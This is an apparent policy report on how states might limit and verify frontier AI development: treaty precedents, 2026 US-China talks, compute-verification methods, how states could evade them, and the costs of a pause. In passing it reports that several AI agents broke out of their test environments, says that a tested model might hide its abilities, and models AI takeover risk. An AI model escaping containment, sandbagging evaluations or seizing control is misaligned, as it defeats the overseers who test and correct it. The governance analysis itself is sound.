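A cheater could also lose its share of whatever members provide each other, such as medical AI, access to computing or protection from attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can share in peaceful nuclear technology. These benefits would appeal most to countries that are behind, which are also the most tempted to cheat in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The leader, however, would have to consider the added safety worth giving away things it could have kept.

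### What Cold War treaties depended on

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons they could count or tests they could detect. Their 1963 treaty with Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. They later worked together on ways of measuring tests in a Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them reach further agreements. The experience supports Bucknall and colleagues' view that rivals can usefully begin with research on verification.

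Each side revealed limited secret information in return for assurance about a particular weapon. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile plant around the clock for up to 13 years and weigh or sometimes x-ray vehicles that left it, but they could not enter the plant. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution, after the host inspected the aircraft. Governments accepted these intrusions because they knew in advance how much the other side would see.

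It also helped that a small violation could not win a war. Aschenbrenner objects that this would not be true of AI. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by setting its limits low. A country that trained a model of twice the legal size would probably still be far from superintelligence, and others would have time to respond. But the draft leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a country that seized its own chips could move quickly and leave others less time. Scher and colleagues say that if members dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

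The treaties were weakest when a member decided to leave. The United States withdrew from the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would stop observing the limits too. MIRI's draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. A country that wanted to race would be unlikely to give up its chips voluntarily, and the others would again have to rely on threats of force.

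The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers lower than it would have been, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining. The world has survived these exceptions, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal, as Scher and colleagues believe, an AI agreement could not allow even one exception. They point out that precedents show states can adopt such measures, but don't prove that the measures would work for AI.

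Another difference is that rivals may have less time to negotiate. START took nine years of on-and-off talks. If AGI is only a few years away, rivals would have to agree much faster, and the technology they were trying to limit would keep changing during the negotiations.

### Diplomacy in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes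 from escalating.

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The dialogue therefore isn't specifically about artificial superintelligence. China's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses the term "artificial intelligence".

The governments did not say what counts as an incident. Stan reports that Washington had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what either side would have to report. For example, several AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, and the announcement does not specify whether a government should report such a case.

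The next round was due in November, when Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen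 meeting settled either question.

Washington has also sought promises from AI companies, which signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. The audits could make American developers more careful, but they don't apply to Chinese ones.

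Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States may resist the plan. It has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that dialogue must not drift toward global governance, which he called "a globalist scheme of control".

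None of these arrangements limits how much compute a developer may use, how capable its models may become or how much AI research it may automate. They also don't give the United States and China any right to inspect each other's data centers. MIRI's plan for building up to a moratorium also begins with hotlines, joint declarations and voluntary disclosures, so the agreements of 2026 could be early steps toward limits. The plan's next steps include advance notice of large training runs and yearly confidential reports on the most powerful systems, neither of which the two governments have publicly offered each other.

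## How compliance could be checked

Advance notices and yearly reports are of little use unless the other government can check them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centers, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that training across many sites would work almost as well as training at one. They were less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, where even five years of work might allow only limited verification.

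### What has to be verified

Governments would need to know where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research. The answers depend on each other, because inspectors can't check what an unknown chip is doing, and a reassuring test of one model proves little if its developer has hidden another.

Most proposals focus on the compute used for training. AI also depends on data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those, while chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the size of a training run is only a proxy for danger.

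Laws and proposals differ on how large a training run must be before it is regulated or banned. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that the European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that California regulates developers above 10²⁶. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴. Two other proposals surveyed by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, would ban runs above 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

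Testing the models directly would be more relevant, but it is harder. A government must be sure it is testing the model its rival really uses, and that the model isn't hiding its abilities. Some chips can already run a test without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these chips could withstand the best state hackers, and they consider the tests themselves immature.

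Every method also has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare.

### The timing test

Verification works only if there is enough time to detect a forbidden project, confirm the finding and respond before the developer finishes.

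The compute used in a run equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the developer sustains, and the length of the run in seconds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this formula for auditing cloud companies. The formula can also be rearranged to give the length of a run. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a developer who sustains 40% of that gets 4 × 10¹⁴. By Rahman's figures, a chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems peaks at 2.25 × 10¹⁵, which gives 9 × 10¹⁴ at 40%.

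The table shows how long a run of 10²⁶ operations would take. Its last column assumes that better algorithms keep cutting the operations needed by two-thirds each year.

| Chips | H100 | GB200 | GB200, after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 13 days | 1.4 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 129 days | 14 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 3.5 years | 143 days |

Suppose a government needs 30 days to notice a suspicious site, 30 to get inspectors inside and 60 to negotiate and act. It would stop a project using 10,000 H100s with more than five months to spare. It would have only nine days to spare if the project used 10,000 GB200s, and would be far too late if the project used 100,000 chips of either type.

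For the largest data centers, monitors must already be in place when training starts, or the warning must come earlier, when somebody buys the chips or builds the data center. A lower limit on training compute makes this more urgent, since 100,000 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations in seven hours.

### Registers and supply-chain records

Under a chip register, owners would report how many AI chips they have and where, and update the record with each sale. Inspectors would then count a random sample. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set this up within a year. A rival would learn from the register how much computing power a country has and where it is, which is a risk if that rival has threatened sabotage.

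New chips are comparatively easy to track because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the two. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track this production, or halt it if tracking failed.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest would be traced with more work, but that roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

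Cloud companies already keep billing and usage records, which could show how much compute each customer used. Auditing these records would reveal details of customers' business, and it would work only if the companies shared their records with each other, since a customer can split a job among several of them. Under the export proposal, companies would report twice a year, which is too slow for a treaty because a 13-day training run could start and finish between two reports.

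Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly how far it was from each server. This method would reveal little besides location, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was two to four years away.

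### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, and they reveal little that it could have kept private. Analysts can identify data centers in the images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. The equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

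Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's mapping may miss sites smaller than 100 megawatts. Electricity records could narrow the search, since data centers draw power steadily day and night. But utilities would have to hand over those records, and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines.

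These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a state having secret sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined hiding data centers on the seabed, where power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours, and many common faults need a person to unplug or clean a part. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely. A secret underwater site would be easiest to spot during construction, when it would need shipyards and cable-laying vessels.

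### Inspectors and power meters

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and watch the gates to stop anyone removing hardware. Governments could start within about a year, using methods from nuclear treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to inspect any site at short notice, though no member has ever used this right. Inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, and they may see equipment that a company or an army wants to keep secret.

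Inspectors can check how a data center's chips are wired without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of about 128, with connections between groups that are fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the constant exchange of updates in a large training run. But slow connections could also prevent legitimate services, such as generating video.

A power meter on the cable into a data center can also help detect training. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which gives its power use a rhythm that serving users lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise defeated most five-minute checks, but with a full day of readings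 the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, daily checks on a thousand data centers would produce about one false alarm a day, few enough for inspectors to follow up. In small tests, the disguise also multiplied the compute needed for the same result by roughly two to four. The power readings were simulated, so the detector's performance at a real data center is still unknown.

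Meters are much worse at measuring how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same researchers measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most work that could be hidden fell to about 6% of capacity.

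### Devices that record what chips do

A device inside or beside each chip could record its work. Putting new monitoring circuits inside AI chips would take years. Harack and colleagues add that a rival could hardly trust these circuits, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Kimpson and colleagues, citing work by O'Gara and others, write that the tamper-resistant monitoring this approach needs does not yet exist.

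Separate devices are more promising because the two countries could build them together from simpler parts. One design puts a small processor next to the AI chip in a sealed case that destroys its secrets, or the chip itself, if someone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart estimated one to two years for development and another for production and installation.

Other devices on the network would record a mathematical fingerprint of all traffic. The fingerprint reveals nothing by itself, but it can later be used to prove whether the operator has handed over the true data. The network recorder in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) was still a schematic design in June 2026, so Harack and colleagues' shortest estimate, that simple devices might take only months to build, looks optimistic.

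### Re-running samples of training

A developer could save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and see whether they got the same result. If a developer had faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 intervals chosen at random would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time.

This confirms only the work a developer declares. To rule out a secret run, inspectors must also show that the declared work used nearly all the available chip time. In a data center with 100,000 GB200s, an unexplained 5% of that time could complete 10²⁶ operations in about eight and a half months.

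Re-running the work also requires access to a developer's most valuable secrets, its code and model weights. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data center that both countries build and guard, which would report only whether the work obeyed the rules. No such data center exists, and each country would have to believe that the other could not hack it.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

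People can reveal a secret site or a false record that no sensor would find. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests rewards, anonymous channels and asylum for informants and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid financial whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, so such programs can work, at least where informants trust the authorities. Informants and interviewees might also disclose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

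Harack and colleagues consider this approach quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. Its reliability depends heavily on the number of staff. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 63% for a project with 1,000 staff and 5% for one with 50.

### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

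Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to recognize. They rely on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and has few ties to the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centers and that no economy could depend on a system nobody had built yet. A country could protect its secrets by keeping training chips separate from those its military uses.

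The commercial data centers of 2026 fit this description poorly. Outsiders can see that a site is enormous, but they may not know who is using it, because AI companies rent space from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes in secret, according to 404 Media. A company training its next commercial model also uses the same kinds of chips and buildings as a superintelligence project would, and the forbidden training run might differ only in size. The data centers are already part of the economy, even though superintelligence is not, so shutting down a suspicious one could cut off thousands of ordinary businesses.

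Katzke and Futerman's claim would be more accurate once a treaty was in force. If the treaty required all large training runs to take place at a few declared sites, training anywhere else would be suspicious, and a power meter might detect it. The clear distinction they expect would exist only if governments created it through rules like this.

Katzke and Futerman also admit in a footnote that such a project could be harder to spot if algorithms improve or training is spread over many sites.

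### What could defeat verification

Better algorithms would weaken both monitoring and deterrence by letting dangerous projects fit in smaller buildings. At the recent pace of improvement, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Satellites begin to miss projects at the 10,000-chip level. Rahman assumes that a treaty restricting research could slow efficiency gains to 50% a year, in which case each tenfold drop in the number of chips needed would take nearly six years.

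A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. But some ideas can be shown to work only in larger experiments, which are easier to notice, and probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative.

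Developers might also spread a training run over many sites, each too small to require registration. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit this way, though much less efficiently. He extrapolates far beyond the largest published experiments, so the result is least certain for the biggest runs. Satellites would be little help in detecting such a project, and he thinks monitoring internet traffic wouldn't help much either. Chip registers would work better, because an inefficient project needs more chips in total. He also recommends whistleblower programs, surprise inspections and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

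Automated research may be the most serious problem, because it need not look like training. A company could use chips meant for serving customers to run thousands of automated researchers. A power meter set to detect the power pattern of training would miss them, and dividing the data center into small groups of chips would not stop them. Inspectors would have to read what the models were writing, probably with the help of other AI, or restrict the chips to approved models. Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than closely monitoring people, but it could still expose every customer's private conversations.

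Finally, a state could keep a stockpile of chips out of the register from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million chips to remain untraced. If these were as fast as H100s, a tenth of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. To run that many, the state would have to hide a site of roughly 100 megawatts or use many small sites, which would be less efficient. If governments tracked all new chips, the stockpile could not grow and would shrink as parts wore out. But algorithms could improve fast enough to make the stockpile more dangerous even as it shrank.

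### How long each method might last

The estimates below are rough. The one for satellites starts from a project that needs 100,000 chips today.

| Method | What would end its usefulness | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Dangerous projects need fewer than 10,000 chips | About two years, or six if a treaty slows research |
| Power meters | Developers rely on automated research or scattered training | Perhaps a few years |
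| Whistleblowers | AI replaces most of the staff | Until companies automate most research, possibly before 2030 |
| Chip registers | Many factories can make advanced chips, or ordinary computers are enough | Probably several years |
| Recording devices | Someone defeats the seals | The life of the chips, once the devices exist |
| Re-running samples | Too much work takes place on undeclared chips | As long as registers remain nearly complete |
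| Inspections | A government refuses entry | As long as the agreement holds |

Governments can monitor AI projects by satellite without a rival's permission, but this may be among the first verification methods to stop working. Most of the longer-lasting methods require the rival's consent, so governments that want to use them would have to negotiate access while they can still see most large projects by satellite.

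No single method is good enough, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends six layers of checks that cover each other's weaknesses. Three independent methods that each had a 60% chance of catching a violation would together have a 94% chance. But re-running samples, power meters and recording devices all depend on knowing where the chips are, so a hidden stockpile of chips could evade all three.

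If leaders wanted an agreement before better verification equipment was ready, they could use a much simpler check, because inspectors can confirm that a data center has no power. Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off any chips whose use nobody can verify, but that would also stop permitted work on those chips, such as medical research and business software.

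## What restraint could cost

Switching off chips would stop some medical research, and a long halt to AI development could do far more harm. If superintelligence would bring cures for most diseases, people who could have been cured will die during the delay. Restraint could also make the world less safe, for instance by giving a less careful developer time to take the lead.

### Deaths during a delay

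In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that, for humanity, building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could prevent most such deaths.

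He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If a launch had a chance x of killing everybody, people could then expect to live (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 years unless x is above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

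Few people propose never launching, so the more useful calculation is how long to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Waiting adds to life expectancy until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column shows the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, calculated with the formula.

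| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the chance of killing everyone is still almost one in five. Another year of work would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a successful launch would have saved most of them.

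That death rate is too high for short delays because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are not close to death. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best choice in the model would be to wait until the risk fell to about 6% instead of 19%, although the rate would rise as today's population aged. The results also depend on how much people discount the future. At 3% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years if the starting risk is 50% and yearly progress is 1%.

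A larger objection is that the model counts only people who are already alive. The mathematician Haggstrom raises this in *Full speed ahead!* and also complains that the model leaves out people's actual preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes the gamble. Bostrom presents his calculation as one perspective among several and says it doesn't settle policy. If future generations count for much, extinction is far worse than the model assumes, and waiting longer is worthwhile.

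The argument doesn't support racing either. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and get help from it. He therefore favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer with a rival close behind might reach AGI quickly and then be unable to pause.

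The harm from delay also depends on what governments forbid. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die in those ten years, though superintelligence could not have saved all of them. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan in which AI would still reach the level of top human experts by 2035 and could do a lot of medical research by then. The draft by Scher and colleagues would sacrifice much more, because it would hold most new models below the 2025 level, perhaps for decades.

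### When others keep going

Rivals can still learn from a developer that has stopped. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is fairly optimistic about slowing American companies without waiting for China. It argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distill and less to steal. In an illustrative example, a cap on each company's risk cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead.

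Gan starts from the same figures but gets a worse result by adding a follower that keeps racing. In this model, the cap makes American AI less dangerous but raises the risk for the world as a whole. It slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower can catch up. Bostrom's advice to pause late is therefore good for a developer without rivals but risky for one whose rival won't stop. Better security would help because the follower could learn less from the leader.

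A strict national rule could also drive developers abroad. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* warns that American laboratories might try to leave, or might quickly become irrelevant if they stayed. The shortage of advanced chips elsewhere limits this danger for now.

### Jumps after a pause

If governments stop companies from training stronger models but let them keep buying chips, unused computing capacity builds up, which is known as an overhang. If capacity doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause as they had before it. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a training run could be effectively 144 times as large. Developers might then skip several generations of AI that researchers would otherwise have studied and society would have had time to get used to.

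It is hard to say how big the jump after a pause would be. *Cruxes for overhang* puts it somewhere between progress resuming at its old speed and catching up completely. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* found no clear case of such a jump, but this is only mildly reassuring, since few technologies have an input that improves as fast as AI chips do. A pause that ended suddenly, because a law expired or a rival's breakthrough frightened the government, would be more dangerous than one that ended in stages.

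Extra chips could make a delayed restart safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a developer that starts a year late, by which time its compute has quadrupled. It can then match its full-speed progress with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. In one scenario, this reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%. Customers would get no service for two years, and the result assumes that safety research is productive enough, which nobody has measured. Somebody would also have to stop the developer from using the spare chips to go faster.

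Growing stocks of chips would also make a pause harder to enforce. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, a secret project initially needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but less than six after two years. Each country has to pay for ever closer monitoring to have time to respond, and after about 19 months the agreement is no longer worth the cost. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months. These durations depend on invented payoffs, but both are far shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project recommends. An agreement that long would probably have to limit the number of chips too.

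### Military exemptions and bad timing

Governments would be tempted to exempt their armed forces from a pause. Bostrom expects that AI work would then move from civilian companies to the military, where more of it would serve destructive purposes and the public would see less of it. Alignment work might be less competent, and the people in charge of the most advanced AI would be better placed to stage a coup. The exemption would also undermine an international pause, because each country would have to assume that its rivals' militaries were still making progress. To include the military in the pause, governments would have to let rivals' inspectors into military data centers, which they may be less willing to open than any other site.

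A pause could also come too early. If governments stopped development years before AI was dangerous, people might conclude that the warnings were false and be less willing to stop once the danger was real. The six-month pause that campaigners requested in March 2023 might have had this effect, since the models that followed GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that even an ignored call for a pause can discredit the people who made it.

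Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so it is better to set limits too early than too late. The time to react could be very short. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A government that needed three months to respond to a warning would act too late to prevent most of that danger.

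Governments can reduce this problem by preparing for restraint before they decide whether to impose it. They could set up chip registers, train inspectors and pass the necessary laws without yet stopping anyone. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with very little setup, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, because leaders could find a reason to wait a little longer each time the launch date came. The danger is greatest under a global ban, since no country would continue development. The Statement on Superintelligence would be open to this objection, because opponents of lifting its proposed ban could always deny that the required "broad scientific consensus" existed.

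### Power over the world's chips

Enforcing a global limit requires the ability to find the world's AI chips and stop people from using them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses building such controls into chips, warns that the system would have "significant potential for abuse". A government that controlled it could cut off a political opponent or a commercial competitor on a safety pretext. If the United States and China ran it together, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could keep every other country permanently behind and secretly exempt themselves from the rules.

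*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes safeguards that would limit the rules to real threats to international security and to specialized AI chips, never personal devices. Any one of several major states could license a chip to operate, so disabling it would require all of them to agree.

If the United States and China could both issue licenses, neither could shut down the other's AI in an unrelated dispute, but each could also keep licensing its own chips after breaking the agreement. This proposed safeguard would therefore protect great powers without restraining them much. Smaller countries would need at least one great power willing to license their chips.

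A government could also abuse such rules within its own country. A cap on each company's estimated risk depends on judgment, whereas a limit on the share of compute spent on research treats all companies alike. The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best rule in principle, but admits that a malicious government could more easily use it against a company it disliked.

A limit would need less surveillance than critics often claim. Inspectors could watch the few large sites where frontier training takes place without looking at anyone's laptop or phone. Governments have controlled plutonium and enriched uranium for decades without policing all of ordinary life.

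This is a good reply if the limit is high and the pause is short. If algorithms keep improving at the recent pace, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 15 in eight years. Enforcement would then have to reach universities and small businesses. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would slow this trend, but it would mean policing what scientists study as well as which buildings they use. The fear of an intrusive regime is much more reasonable for a ban of several decades than for a two-year pause on the largest training runs.

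### Building a lead and spending it

Some people hope to avoid both a close race and a treaty by getting well ahead and then slowing down. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead for this reason, and Amodei wants chip controls to give democracies a buffer. Bostrom finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive. It needs no new enforcement body, and it can't become a permanent ban, since it ends when a competitor catches up.

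The strategy's value depends on how long the lead is. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that strong international cooperation could provide about ten years for safety work, while a lead secured by the US government could provide one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have two to nine months, which he expects it to use for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that such a company is one to 12 months ahead and warns that its plan would not ensure a high degree of safety.

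In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's model, a developer had to pause for at least six months, or 11 if it had been racing. A six-month lead might just cover the 11-month pause if Gan is right that a follower would need a year to catch up. But a leader that paused for the whole year would give up the advantage it had raced to win.

When two developers are nearly tied, neither has a lead that would let it slow down and stay ahead, and that is also when they have the most reason to cut corners. In late 2026, the measured leads were a matter of months, and Bostrom thought it was unclear who was ahead.

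The United States could be well ahead of China while its best company was barely ahead of the next American one. That company couldn't pause alone without losing its lead, so the government would have to slow all of them together. The AI Futures Project suggests several ways to do this. The government could temporarily stop companies from improving their models, or require them to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research. The government could also forbid them to use models less than nine months old for AI research.

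Even a leader with enough time to pause might not do so, because at any point one more training run could look more valuable, and the leader could promise to stop afterward. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a leading company would usually prefer to proceed, accepting a large chance of an AI takeover to improve its odds of winning. However, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" until developers had shared safety standards.

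OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. This is a sound argument for a law, but it also gives a company an excuse not to slow down until one passes. A company's promise to slow down would be easier to believe if it named the test results that would trigger a pause and let outsiders judge those results. Foreign rivals would need more assurance, because they can see the company's lead growing but can't see whether it intends to pause.

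### How the strategies could fail

In the table, one-sided restraint includes using up a lead over rivals. Each strategy could fail in other ways, such as sabotage leading to war.

| Strategy | What it needs | Most likely failure | Whether anyone could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | The racer wins, avoids war and keeps control of its AI | A close rival leaves no time for safety work, and the winner builds AI it can't control | Probably not, if the AI is powerful enough to resist |
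| Deterrence | Rivals can see dangerous projects and make believable threats to stop them | Sabotage delays a project, and both sides hide and fortify their work | Yes, through negotiation, unless the conflict has escalated to nuclear war |
| Agreement | Members can detect cheating in time and are willing to respond | A member cheats or leaves, and the race starts again with more chips | Usually, if the others notice before the cheater builds something decisive |
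| One-sided restraint | The lead is longer than the safety work takes, and rivals can't steal the technology | A less careful rival catches up | Often, because the leader can restart, but not if the rival has already lost control of its AI |

A government that paused AI development unnecessarily could resume it, though this would not bring back the people who had died in the meantime. Losing control of a superintelligence could leave no one with a second chance. This is a strong reason to prefer the risk of pausing unnecessarily, but it applies less to a permanent enforcement regime, because a body that controlled all advanced AI could become nearly as hard to remove as a victorious dictator. Its powers would therefore need to be limited before it received them.
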